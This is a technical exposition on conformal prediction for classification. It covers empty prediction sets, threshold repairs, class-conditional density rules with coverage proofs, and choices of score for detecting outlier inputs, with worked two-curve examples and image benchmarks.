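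The condition is sufficient but not necessary when there are more than two classes. If we add a third bell curve, centred at 8, to the two in the example, at most two classes have a non-negligible posterior at any point, so the largest posterior is always very close to 0.5 or above. Three thresholds of 0.45 therefore leave no empty set, even though they sum to 1.35.

### Filling the gap with one label

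Ha (1997), in *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR*, describes a rule that never returns an empty set. It keeps every class whose posterior exceeds the threshold and, if none does, returns the class with the highest posterior. In Ha's test on handwritten digits, where a neural network estimated the posteriors, the rule gave a better trade-off between errors and set size than two rules of thumb. Always including the top label is still common practice.

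Sadinle and colleagues describe a more general version, in which any ordinary classifier supplies a label wherever the set would be empty. Their Theorem 8 shows that the resulting average set size is between S and S plus the share of inputs whose sets were originally empty, where S is the smallest average set size that any classifier can achieve if it meets the class-specific coverage requirements and never returns an empty set.

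Filling adds one label to each empty set, so it raises the average by the share of empty sets. The average before filling cannot exceed S, because the original classifier is the solution to an easier problem, one that allows empty sets.

In the two-curve example, filling the empty sets raises the average set size from 0.959 to 1, the smallest possible without empty sets, and raises coverage from 95% to 97.7%. But achieving this minimum is only a weak reason to prefer a particular way of filling them. In the three-class simulation at α = 0.2, any way of dividing the unlabelled space among the classes also gives an average of 1, even assigning all of it to one arbitrary class.

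The objective favors empty sets because it scores a set with no labels as better than a set with one. Sadinle and colleagues mention an alternative that counts only the labels beyond the first, so that an empty set and a single label get the same penalty. This makes empty sets less likely but doesn't prevent them, because a classifier that covers enough inputs with single labels already has a penalty of zero, and adding labels to its empty sets can't lower it.

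### Lowering the thresholds

To find ambiguous inputs, Sadinle and colleagues recommend a repair called accretive completion, which lowers the thresholds until they sum to at most one.

1. Start with the thresholds that meet the coverage requirements. If their sum is at most one, stop.
2. For each label in turn, calculate what the average set size would be if its threshold were slightly lower.
3. Lower the threshold that increases the average the least, and keep the others as they are.
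4. Repeat until the sum is at most one.

The procedure never raises a threshold, so no class loses coverage. It is greedy, taking the best single step each time, and only approximates the best final combination.

Another simulation had three classes, one of them well separated from the other two. At 95% coverage, the separate class had a threshold of 0.99. Completion lowered it to 0.206 and changed the other two thresholds only slightly, because extending the separate class filled most of the gap without creating much overlap. The final prediction sets contained 1.028 labels on average. For the iris flowers, the thresholds fell to 0.376, 0.203 and 0.411. Only one of the 150 flowers then received two labels, and it lay on the boundary between *virginica* and *versicolor*.

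A single threshold for all labels allows fewer such adjustments. To rule out empty sets by the sum condition, the classifier must lower the threshold to 1/K, which is 0.1 for ten digits. Sadinle and colleagues therefore prefer separate thresholds, especially when there are many classes.

Sadinle and colleagues tried completion on scanned digits from postal codes, with 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. The classifier estimated the posterior of a digit by its share among the ten most similar training images. They used two thirds of the training images for this and the rest to set the thresholds, with a target of 95% for each digit. Some test images got empty sets. After completion, many of these images received several labels, and the researchers judged many of them ambiguous even to the human eye, which a single label for each would have hidden. The digits 3 and 5 appeared together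 in 109 sets and 4 and 9 in 55, but 0 and 7 never appeared together.

The completed classifier covered 98% of the test images with an average of 1.27 labels per image. Chow's rule averaged 2.09 at the same coverage, since each refusal counted as ten labels. The comparison depends on that way of counting, and someone who receives a refusal need not read it as a list of ten digits.

The averages also depend on details of the method. In his talk, Lei reported 1,918 single labels, 87 pairs and 2 triples for the same number of test images, an average of only 1.045 labels per image. That version had the same target and also used ten neighbours, but did not yet include conformal calibration. With ten neighbours, the estimated posterior can only be a multiple of 0.1, so a small change in how the thresholds are set can alter many sets.

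With two classes, accretive completion has no advantage over filling. Both methods can move the cut-offs in the two-curve example to x = 2. An input at x = 1.99 then gets the single label A, although the posterior for A is only 0.51, so neither method shows the user that the input is ambiguous.

### A defect or a signal

If every input belongs to a known class, an empty set is always wrong, which is the main reason to consider it a defect. Sadinle and colleagues add that a gap appears when the classes are well separated relative to the coverage requirement, so the user could require higher coverage. In the two-curve example, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.023 removes the gap, and the sets still contain only one label on average.

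Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues keep the empty sets and classify them as novelty rejections, while they classify two-label sets as ambiguity rejections. They accept only single labels and derive how often these are wrong. Suppose the overall coverage is exactly 1 − α and there are two classes. Every empty set is a miss and no two-label set is, so the remaining misses all fall on single labels. The error rate among single labels is therefore

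(α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets)

In the example, this is (0.05 − 0.0407) / 0.9593, or about 1%. The table compares three ways of treating inputs between 1.645 and 2.355.

| Output in the gap | Coverage | Average set size | Error rate of single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 95.0% | 0.959 | 1.0% |
| Label with the higher posterior | 97.7% | 1 | 2.3% |
| {A, B} | 99.1% | 1.041 | 1.0% |

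About a third of the labels forced on inputs in the gap are wrong. Leaving these inputs unlabelled or giving them both labels makes sense if a person can examine them. If the next step needs a label and nobody can intervene, assigning the more likely label is better because it is usually right.

Calling the empty sets novelty rejections is harder to justify when the score is a posterior. In the two-curve example with posteriors, the empty sets lie where the classes meet, so they are ambiguity rejections. In one of their experiments, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues instead score each label by the distance from the input to the nearest example with that label. An input far from every class then gets a poor score for every label, so an empty set can indicate novelty.

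The distinction affects the error estimate too. A user can estimate the shares of empty and single-label sets from a batch of unlabelled inputs and put them into the formula. Suppose 10% of the batch are outliers at x = 10. They all get the label B, and the formula gives an error rate of 1.4%. The actual rate is about 11%, because every label given to an outlier is wrong.

Lei notes that inputs with empty sets sometimes look like outliers and are sometimes highly ambiguous. Both can be true of posterior-based sets, since an unknown class may lie between known ones. If a new class has a standard deviation of 1, about 28% of its inputs fall into the gap when its centre is at x = 2, but practically none do when its centre is at x = 10. Sadinle and colleagues suggest searching for new classes among inputs with empty or large sets, which could reveal the class at 2 but would miss the one at 10.

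Any repair that removes all empty sets also reduces the outlier abstention rate to zero, so someone who expects outliers has a reason to keep the empty sets. But keeping them helps only with outliers whose posteriors are spread over several labels. The sets for other outliers depend on how the model extrapolates. In one simulation, Sadinle and colleagues estimated the posteriors both from smoothed densities and from the 15 nearest neighbours. The two methods gave similar regions where the data were dense and very different regions where the data were sparse.

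## Thresholding class-conditional densities, step by step

At x = 10, the posterior rule returns {B}, but thresholding each class's density separately returns the empty set, because the densities of A and B are both close to zero.

### Ambiguity rejection and distance rejection

Refusing inputs that lie in a sparse region is an older idea than conformal prediction. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, attribute it to Dubuisson and Masson (1993). Dubuisson and Masson called Chow's rule "ambiguity rejection" and added "distance rejection", which rejects an input when the marginal density p(x) is below a threshold. With three classes, an input between the classes then gets all three labels, and an input far from all of them gets none.

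*On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) applied both rules to a device that must warn the driver when a converter wears out. The researchers had measurements from only two converters, one fresh and one so worn that emissions reached the limit. Getting more would have taken long, costly runs on engine test benches, so the program had to handle states of wear it had no examples of. It labelled a converter good or bad only if one posterior exceeded 0.7 and the estimated marginal density was at least 0.02. A low density does not distinguish a half-worn converter from a completely worn-out one, so the researchers also marked out a region for each case by hand. They had not yet measured how often the method raised false alarms.

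A single threshold on p(x) works badly for rare classes. If class B made up 1% of the inputs in the two-curve example, a threshold that accepts 95% of all inputs would be about 0.049, but the marginal density at the centre of B would be only 0.004. The rule would reject about 97% of B inputs as outliers. According to Le Capitaine and Frélicot, later work introduced a separate threshold for each class.

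### The procedure

Hechtlinger and colleagues also use one threshold per class, which they set by conformal calibration. For each class y, training works as follows.

1. Split the labelled inputs of class y into two parts.
2. Fit an estimate of the density p(x|y) to the first part.
3. Compute the estimated density at every input in the second part.
4. Take a low quantile of these values, at level α, as the threshold t_y.

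To classify a new input x, compute its estimated density under every class and return

C(x) = {y : p̂(x|y) ≥ t_y}

where p̂ is the estimate. If x reaches none of the thresholds, the set is empty. Hechtlinger and colleagues keep these empty sets on purpose, as a way of answering "I don't know".

Step 2 works with any density estimator. Hechtlinger and colleagues mostly use a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each training input and averages the bumps. The distance to the k-th nearest training input of the class is a faster alternative. The threshold depends only on ranks, so the estimated densities can be inaccurate as long as they put the inputs in the right order. In the two-curve example, scoring label A by −|x| gives the same sets as scoring it by the true density.

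The Neyman–Pearson lemma also applies to this rule. For the posterior rule, f was p(x|y) and g was the marginal density p(x). If we replace g with the constant 1, its integral over a region is the region's length or volume. By the lemma, {x : p(x|y) ≥ t} is then the smallest region that contains the required share of the class. Every unit of length now adds the same amount to the integral, so, unlike with posteriors, a stretch that contains almost none of the class adds too much length to be worth including.

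### The rank rule and the proof of coverage

The exact threshold comes from Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. Let n be the number of held-out inputs of class y. The p-value of label y for a new input x is

p = (1 + number of held-out inputs of class y whose density is at most p̂(x|y)) / (n + 1)

The classifier keeps the label if p > α. This happens exactly when the density of x is at least a threshold, the k-th smallest of the n held-out densities, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number.

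With 199 held-out inputs and α = 0.05, k is 0.05 · 200 = 10. An input whose density equals the tenth smallest held-out density has a p-value of 11/200 = 0.055 and keeps the label. An input with a slightly lower density has a p-value of 10/200 = 0.05 and loses it.

The proof of class-specific coverage applies the usual conformal rank argument within each class. Because p̂ was fitted without the held-out inputs, the density of a new input from class y is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 if the new input is exchangeable with them and there are no ties. The classifier drops label y only if this rank is k or lower, which happens with probability k/(n + 1), at most α.

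Ties can only raise the coverage, because an input that ties with the threshold keeps its label.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how common each class is. If a disease becomes ten times as common, coverage stays at 95% or more for each class and therefore for any mixture of them. But patients within each class must still resemble the earlier ones, so the guarantee would no longer hold if a new scanner altered every image.

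Hechtlinger and colleagues claim exact coverage for every sample size, but their formula for the quantile leaves out the "+ 1" for the new input, an omission that Vovk's rule avoids. With 200 held-out inputs, their formula gives the eleventh smallest density, and a new member of the class falls below that with probability 11/201, or 5.5%, rather than the intended 5%. The difference is larger in small classes. With 10 held-out inputs, the formula gives the lowest density, and a new member falls below that 9% of the time.

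They also describe a version that uses the same inputs to fit the density and set the threshold, without splitting the data. Its coverage is only approximate and approaches 1 − α as the number of inputs in each class grows. Splitting makes the coverage exact but leaves fewer inputs for fitting the density, which can make the sets larger.

Even with exact calibration, the 95% is an average over all possible held-out samples. If there are no ties, the class's actual coverage from a single sample follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k (*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, 2023). With 199 held-out inputs, this distribution has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With 19, the actual coverage is below 90% for about one sample in seven.

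### A tiny class prevents all abstention

The p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), its value when x has a lower density than every held-out input. With 18 held-out inputs this minimum is 1/19, or about 0.053, so at α = 0.05 the classifier keeps the label for every input, however unusual. To be able to exclude a label, the classifier needs at least 1/α − 1 held-out inputs from that class, which is 9 at α = 0.1, 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01.

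The rule must work this way to guarantee coverage. Eighteen inputs are too few to locate the lowest 5% of a class, so the only safe choice is to exclude nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore recommend at least about 1/α examples of each class.

If even one class has fewer held-out examples than the minimum, the classifier never abstains. Suppose we add a third class, C, to the two bell curves and have only ten held-out examples of it. At x = 10, labels A and B drop out but C remains, so the outlier gets {C}, which looks like a confident answer. Every other input that would have had an empty set also gets {C}, wherever the centre of C lies.

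Such classes are common in collections with many rare species. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports that the median class has three held-out examples in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs, and two in iNaturalist-2018, a collection of wildlife photographs. With class-by-class calibration at α = 0.05, every prediction set would include at least half of the labels.

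The user can instead raise the error level of a tiny class. Three held-out examples are enough for α = 0.25, but a quarter of the true members would lose their label. Hechtlinger and colleagues suggest leaving very small classes out of every set. The omitted classes then have zero coverage, but the overall coverage can still meet its target if they are rare enough.

Another option is to use a larger class's threshold for a small class. This is reasonable for posteriors, which have the same scale for every class, but the scale of densities varies between classes. In the two-curve example, the threshold for A at α = 0.05 is 0.058. If class B has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, its density never exceeds 0.133, and A's threshold covers only 80% of B's members. Borrowing p-values does not help either, because computing them requires held-out examples of the small class.

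Octadion and colleagues instead predict each missing threshold from the weights of the classifier's last layer, assuming that classes with similar weights are easily confused and hard to cover. For ImageNet classes without held-out examples, this raised the coverage of the worst class by 0.058 at the same average set size. They use posteriors as scores, and their method guarantees only overall coverage on the classes used for calibration. It is an open question whether anything similar would work for densities.

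### Why sparse regions get empty sets

Because posteriors sum to one across classes, a low enough threshold always leaves at least one class in the prediction set. Class-conditional densities have no such constraint, and all of them can fall below any positive threshold far from the data, leaving the set empty.

The thresholds also limit how much of the line can receive a label. Suppose the density of class y is at least t_y everywhere in a region of length L. The region then contains at least a fraction t_y · L of the class. This fraction cannot exceed 1, so L is at most 1/t_y. With thresholds of 0.058, each label can cover at most about 17 units of the line, and two labels at most about 34. Every other point on the infinite line gets the empty set.

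The same calculation works in any number of dimensions if we replace length with volume. It also works for a kernel density estimate, since the sum of its bumps integrates to one. Even a poor estimate leaves most of an unbounded space unlabelled, though it may put the labelled regions in the wrong places.

### The two bell curves at α = 0.05

Here the classifier uses the exact densities of the two-curve example and an error level of 0.05 for each class. The density of A falls equally on both sides of 0, so the 95% of A inputs with the highest density are those within 1.96 of 0. The classifier includes A in the prediction set for inputs from −1.96 to 1.96, and B for inputs from 2.04 to 5.96.

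| x | Density of A | Density of B | Set from posteriors | Set from densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 9 × 10⁻¹² | {A} | empty |
| 0 | 0.399 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | {A} | {A} |
| 1.8 | 0.079 | 0.035 | empty | {A} |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.054 | empty | empty |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.399 | {B} | {B} |
| 7 | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0044 | {B} | empty |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | {B} | empty |

The set at x = 10 is now empty, as intended. A gap between the classes remains, but it is 0.08 units wide instead of 0.71.

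The set includes label A for 95% of A inputs and for the 2.1% of B inputs that lie below 1.96. By symmetry the same holds for B, so the average set size is 0.95 + 0.021, or about 0.971. No point gets two labels, so the other 2.9% of inliers get an empty set. Most of them, 2.5% of all inliers, lie in the outer tails, below −1.96 or above 5.96, and the remaining 0.4% lie in the gap.

The posterior rule has the same coverage and a smaller average set size, 0.959, as it must by the theorem of Sadinle and colleagues. Both rules miss the true label of 5% of inliers, but the posterior rule gives a single wrong label to 0.9% of inliers, compared with 2.1% for the density rule. This is because most of the posterior rule's misses are empty sets near x = 2, where a label is most likely to be wrong, while half of the density rule's misses are on unusual inputs in the outer tails, whose labels were never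 in doubt.

The narrow gap results from the choice of error level and disappears at α = 0.0455, when the two intervals meet at x = 2. At α = 0.01 the intervals overlap between 1.42 and 2.58, so inputs there get {A, B}, while x = 10 still gets the empty set. Unlike a posterior rule with two classes, this rule can give two labels to an ambiguous input and none to a distant one.

If the thresholds are set from 199 held-out inputs per class, the gap might not appear at α = 0.05 either. If the actual coverage of A is one standard deviation above or below 95%, the edge of its interval moves to about 2.11 or 1.85. This variation is larger than the gap, so some calibration samples would produce a small overlap instead.

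### Adding and removing classes

Each class has its own density and threshold, which don't depend on the other classes. A new class can therefore be added by fitting a density to its examples and setting a threshold, without changing the regions of the existing classes. For example, if a new class C has a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 1 and enough held-out examples, the prediction set at x = 10 changes from the empty set to {C}, and the sets between −1.96 and 5.96 stay the same.

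Deleting a class is just as simple. If we delete B, its members become outliers, and the classifier returns the empty set for 97.9% of them. A classifier based on posteriors would label every B input A, because the posterior of A is one everywhere when A is the only remaining label.

In practice, though, the density is usually fitted to features from a neural network trained to separate a particular list of classes. One could add a density for dogs without retraining the car-and-truck network, but it might overlap with the density for trucks.

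A user can also choose a separate error level for each class. Vovk mentions spam filters, where losing a genuine email usually does more harm than letting a spam message through. A user could set α = 0.01 for genuine email and α = 0.1 for spam, so that only 1% of genuine messages lose their correct label. This would require at least 99 held-out genuine emails and at least 9 held-out spam messages.

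### No comparison between classes

The rule tests each class separately, so it accepts class A whenever x is typical enough of A, even if x fits class B much better. This drawback was small with two equally wide bell curves but grows when one class is more spread out.

If B keeps its mean of 4 but has a standard deviation of 3, its 95% interval runs from −1.88 to 9.88 and includes almost all of A's interval. About 94% of inputs from A get both labels, including those at x = 0, where the posterior of A is 0.88. The average set size is 1.55, compared with 1.36 for the posterior rule at the same class-specific coverage.

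Hechtlinger and colleagues propose a score that restores some of the comparison. It subtracts the densities of the other classes, multiplied by a constant λ:

score(x, y) = p(x|y) − λ · (sum of p(x|y′) over all other classes y′)

On iris data, they found that this gave boundaries close to those of ordinary classifiers and left the space far from the data unlabelled. They don't say how to choose λ, but the choice matters in the two-curve example. With standard deviations of 1 and λ = 1, the interval of A becomes −2.16 to 1.82, so the gap between the classes widens and fewer inliers get a wrong label. But if λ is above about 4.1, more than 5% of A inputs have a negative score, so the threshold becomes negative. At x = 10 both densities are nearly zero, so both scores are too, which puts them above the threshold. The outlier therefore gets {A, B}, because the classifier no longer abstains far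 from the data.

Comparing each class with the inputs that arrive after training can also improve outlier detection. Guan and Tibshirani tested a method that does this on simulated data with two known classes and a group of outliers, using 500 test inputs from each. Their method abstained on more outliers than the density rule did and labelled more inliers correctly. They add that at a small α, the density rule may label many outliers that lie far from the training data.

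### Iris flowers and photographs

Hechtlinger and colleagues first illustrated their method on iris flowers, with sepal and petal length as the features and α = 0.05. The standard classifiers gave every point in the plane a label, and one of them divided the plane into an infinite strip with a half-plane on each side. The density rule drew a bounded region around each species. It gave two labels to points where regions overlapped and no label to points outside every region. They did not test the rule on any other flowers, so the example does not show how well it detects outliers.

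Their larger experiment used more than 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. They removed the last layer of Xception, a pretrained image classifier, and used the 2,048 numbers that the remaining network computes for each photograph as features. They then fitted a kernel density estimate for each of the 1,000 classes.

As a check, they labelled each validation image with the class that gave it the highest density. This was correct for 72.1% of images, compared with 79% for the original Xception network, so the separate densities retained much of the information about the classes. However, Xception had learned its features by telling the same 1,000 classes apart, so only the final step left out the comparison between classes.

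Evaluation was slow because the classifier had to compute the distance from a new image to every training image used in the kernel density estimates. If half of the training images are used, that means about 600,000 distances in 2,048 dimensions, or 1.2 billion differences between features. The layer that the densities replaced needs about 2 million multiplications. Hechtlinger and colleagues hoped that faster estimators would solve this, as long as they preserved the order of the densities.

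They tested three kinds of outlier and compared the results with those of Inception-v4, another ImageNet classifier.

| Input | Number | Error level α | Empty sets | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | Average probability of 0.08 for "kite", its top label |
| Paintings by Jackson Pollock | 11 | 0.5 | 11 | Above 0.5 for one label on 7 paintings |
| Photograph of a boxing match | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.38 for "volleyball" |

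The noise images are the only outliers tested at an error level someone might use in practice. A low α makes it harder to exclude a label, so 100 empty sets out of 100 is a good result. But Inception-v4 was not confident on these images, so a threshold on its top probability would probably have rejected most of them too. The test therefore does not show that densities work better than posteriors.

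The paintings make a better case for densities because Inception-v4 confidently gave most of them labels such as "spider web" and "poncho". But at α = 0.5, the prediction sets omit the correct label for half of all ordinary photographs, and about a quarter of the validation images got an empty set. If the paintings had been no more unusual than those images, the chance of all 11 getting empty sets would have been less than one in a million. So the rule did detect that the paintings were unusual, but Hechtlinger and colleagues do not report whether it would have at α = 0.05.

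For the boxing photograph, the lowest error level α that gave an empty set was 0.55. The sets never shrink as α falls, so at α = 0.05 the photograph would have received at least one label. This is evidence against the rule at ordinary error levels, although a single photograph is weak evidence about outliers in general.

The samples are also small. Even if the 11 paintings were a random sample of some kind of outlier, abstaining on all 11 would be compatible with an abstention rate as low as 76% on such outliers. The paintings were all by one painter, so the result is even weaker evidence about other images.

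Later tests used stronger networks and outliers that were harder to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its outliers from ImageNet's own validation set, so they come from the same collection as the inliers. It compares 21 detection methods on eight networks, with the threshold set so that 95% of inliers pass. With the best combination of method and network, 64.4% of the outliers also passed, so the classifier abstained on the other 35.6%. For ResNet-50, an older network, 80.2% passed even with the best method.

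For six of the eight networks, the best method was a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the centre of a class, relative to how much the features vary in each direction. If the classes are bell-shaped and equally spread out, this distance ranks images in the same order as their density. The method is therefore similar to the rule in this section, although the test used one threshold for all classes. Its lead over the next best method was only 2.1 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 2.8 points on the strongest network.

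## Choosing a score that can tell an unusual input

Conformal calibration guarantees coverage even for random scores, but such scores are useless for abstaining. In the two-curve example at α = 0.05, the classifier would keep each label 95% of the time, whatever the input, so it would drop both labels for 0.25% of inputs, inliers and outliers alike. Abstaining on outliers requires a score that ranks them below nearly all members of every class.

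Held-out data from the known classes cannot show whether a score can detect unusual inputs. Suppose the score for class A equals the class's true density up to x = 6 and equals 1 beyond that. Only one A input in a billion lies beyond 6, so the threshold and the coverage hardly change, and no realistic test on held-out inputs would find the fault. But 1 is higher than A's density ever gets, so every outlier beyond 6 gets label A.

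### Ordering consistency

Hechtlinger and colleagues require only that the estimated density rank inputs correctly, which they call ordering consistency. If we list every pair of inputs where the true density of the first exceeds that of the second by more than some margin Δ, we should get nearly the same list using the estimated density.

The density estimate only has to put inputs in the right order, because calibration uses only the ranks of the densities. Statisticians usually hold density estimates to a stricter standard, a small integrated squared error ∫ (p̂(x|y) − p(x|y))² dx, which is very hard to achieve with hundreds of features.

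Hechtlinger and colleagues left the theory for later work, and it doesn't settle how much each wrongly ordered pair should count, which matters for outliers. Weighting pairs by how often such inputs occur in class A gives the faulty score above almost no errors, since almost no A inputs lie beyond 6, while weighting them by the space they take up gives it many. Abstention depends on the order in regions with no data to learn it from, so every practical score relies on an assumption about those regions.

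### Kernel density and nearest neighbours

For a class with n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ of d features each, a kernel density estimate with bell-shaped bumps of width h is

p̂(x|y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) / (h√(2π))^d

where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the ordinary distance between two inputs. The estimate assumes that the density changes little over a distance of h, which the user has to choose. If h is very small, the nearest training input dominates the sum, and the score ranks inputs by their distance to it. If h is very large, the bumps merge into one, and the score ranks inputs by their distance to the class mean.

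With many features, rounding can also stop a classifier from ever abstaining. Suppose a class has 2,048 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two members is then about 4,096, so with h = 1 each exponential is around e⁻²⁰⁴⁸, which a computer rounds to zero. The held-out inputs all get a density of zero, so the threshold is zero and every outlier is accepted. Coverage is 100%, so the guarantee still holds. Computing the logarithm of the density directly avoids the problem.

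The nearest-neighbour score uses r_k(x), the distance from x to the k-th nearest training input of the class. It corresponds to the density estimate

p̂(x|y) = k / (n · V · r_k(x)^d)

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Because this falls as r_k(x) rises, −r_k(x) puts inputs in the same order and is simpler to compute. The estimate assumes that the density is roughly constant within the ball that reaches to the k-th neighbour.

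A small k makes the score sensitive to single labelling errors. If one training input at x = 10 is mislabelled as A, then with k = 1 an outlier at x = 10 has a distance of zero and gets label A. With k = 10 and a thousand training inputs, its distance is more than 7, because the other neighbours belong to the real class A. But a large k penalizes rare varieties. With k = 10, a genuine variety with only five training examples can look like an outlier.

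Both scores require the classifier to store the training inputs and search them each time it receives a new input. They also depend on the units used for each measurement. If a botanist records petal length in millimetres and sepal length in centimetres, a given difference in petal length counts ten times as much as the same difference in sepal length.

### Mahalanobis distance and Gaussian mixtures

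The Mahalanobis distance removes this dependence on units. For a class with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together, its square is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If the class is Gaussian, the logarithm of its density is a constant minus D²/2, where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the class mean, so −D² ranks inputs in the same order as the density. Take two features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The point (1.5, 1.5) has a squared distance of 2.5, while (1.5, −1.5) has 22.5 because its features have opposite signs, and in this class they usually have the same sign. About 95% of the class has a squared distance below 6, so a cutoff of 6 accepts the first point and rejects the second.

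Estimating a covariance matrix for each class takes a lot of data. With 2,048 features, the matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and the estimate has no inverse if the class has fewer training inputs than features, as would happen with ImageNet's roughly 1,200 images per class. A common solution is to estimate one matrix from all classes together, which assumes that they have the same covariance. This also saves computing time, because the classifier can transform each input once and then measure Euclidean distances to the class means.

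Mahalanobis distance fails as a score when a class consists of separate groups. Suppose half of a class lies around 0 and half around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The class mean is 5, so an input at x = 5 has a distance of zero, the best possible score, although it is five standard deviations from the center of either group.

A Gaussian mixture handles this case by adding up m bell curves, each with its own weight, mean and covariance:

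p̂(x|y) = w₁ · N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_m · N(x; μ_m, Σ_m)

With m = 2, the mixture gives x = 5 a density of about 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.2 at the centre of each group. It requires choosing m and estimating m covariance matrices instead of one. The fit also depends on the starting values, and one curve can shrink onto a single training input, where its height grows without limit. Software usually prevents this by setting a minimum width.

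### A simplified distance for many features

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *MMDCP*, avoid the covariance matrix by ignoring correlations. Their modified Mahalanobis score divides each squared deviation from the class mean by the variance of that feature and adds up the results:

s(x) = (x₁ − μ₁)² / σ₁² + … + (x_d − μ_d)² / σ_d²

A high score means a bad fit. With 2,048 features, the method needs only 4,096 estimates per class, but it misses outliers that only correlations between features would reveal. In the example above, it gives both (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) a score of 4.5.

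In one simulation, Lin and colleagues used four classes with 1,000 features and 1,000 training inputs each. At α = 0.05, their method abstained on every outlier. It had 95.0% coverage and returned exactly one label for nearly every inlier it did not reject. Guan and Tibshirani's method, which uses a density ratio as its score, abstained on 88% of the outliers when it estimated the ratio with random forests and on none when it used logistic regression.

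The simulated outliers suited the score, though, because they had the same mean as one of the classes but a larger variance, and a sum of squares adds up such differences over all features. Suppose a class has independent normal features with standard deviation 1, and the outliers have standard deviation 1.2. With a single feature, a 95% threshold rejects about 10% of the outliers. With 1,000 features, inliers score around 1,000, the threshold is about 1,075, and outliers score around 1,440, so the classifier rejects practically all of the outliers. But outliers with standard deviation 0.8 score around 640, lower than any inlier, so the classifier labels all of them.

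Lin and colleagues also tested the method on two small real datasets, one of wheat seeds and one of control charts, and it abstained on all outliers in both. Coverage was 97.5% on the wheat seeds, with an average of 1.37 labels per set, and 94.5% on the control charts, with an average of 1.46. The wheat result is weak evidence, because the reported rates imply only about ten outliers in the test set. The other method returned all three labels for every wheat seed, probably because it holds back half of a small sample for calibration.

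MMDCP computes the mean and variances from the same training inputs that set the threshold, so those inputs lie slightly closer to the estimated mean than new members of the class do. With 1,000 independent normal features and only 50 training inputs, the average score would be 980 for the training inputs and 1,063 for new members, and at α = 0.05 the threshold would exclude roughly half of the new members. With 1,000 training inputs, it would exclude about 6%.

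Lin and colleagues prove that this error approaches zero as n, the number of training inputs in the class, grows. With probability at least 1 − 2/n², the p-value differs from the one based on the true mean and variances by less than about 11 · √(log n / n). For n = 1,000 this bound is 0.91, which is almost uninformative because p-values lie between 0 and 1. The bound falls to 0.05 only at about 650,000 training inputs per class, so the simulations are much better evidence of coverage than the theorem.

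### Comparisons on photographs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) compared 18 detection methods on photographs, using ResNet-18, a small and now old network, trained on three collections. The table gives the AUROC for three of the methods (random guessing gives 0.5). Near outliers resemble the known classes more than far outliers do.

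| Known classes | Outliers | Top softmax probability | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The nearest-neighbour score beat the softmax probability on far outliers and did about as well on near ones, except on CIFAR-10, where it did better. The Mahalanobis distance did much worse once there were 100 or 200 classes, but variants of it usually did best in the newer *Fi-ImageNet-1k* tests, which have 1,000 classes. So the ranking of the scores depends on the network that supplies the features, and results for one network don't reliably predict results for another.

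Novello and colleagues also used several of these scores to build prediction sets for CIFAR-10. At α = 0.005 the sets based on the Mahalanobis distance held 1.85 labels on average, compared with 2.44 for softmax. This says nothing about abstention, because they first rescaled the scores of all labels at each input so that they sum to one:

exp(s(x, y)) / Σ exp(s(x, y′)), with the sum over all labels y′

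In the two-curve example, rescaling the scores −x²/2 and −(x − 4)²/2 in this way gives exactly the posteriors. At x = 10, the score is −50 for A and −18 for B. Both are very low, but rescaling raises B's value to almost 1, so the prediction set for the outlier is again {B}. Even a good distance score can no longer identify outliers if a later step only compares the labels' scores with one another.

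### When outliers have a higher density than inliers

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported the best-known failure of densities in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). They used the photographs in CIFAR-10 to train models that estimate a density over whole images, pixel by pixel. The models gave images of house numbers a higher density than they gave CIFAR-10's test images. A density threshold would therefore accept the house numbers more readily than the photographs.

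Part of their explanation was that house-number images have a similar average colour to the photographs but vary less, so they lie near the middle of the cloud of photographs. With many features, the middle of a cloud has a high density but contains almost no data. For example, in a class with 1,000 independent normal features of standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the mean, but a member's squared distance from the mean is about 1,000, give or take 45. An input with a squared distance of 640 has a density e¹⁸⁰ times as high as that of a typical member, although the class practically never produces such an input. MMDCP's score would miss these same low-variance outliers.

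A possible fix is to reject inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Coverage stays at 95% if each side rejects 2.5% of the class. With 1,000 features this catches the outlier, because typical inputs are very different from inputs of high density. With one feature the two are nearly the same, so the fix does harm by rejecting class A inputs within 0.03 of the centre and moving the class's outer limits from 1.96 to 2.24.

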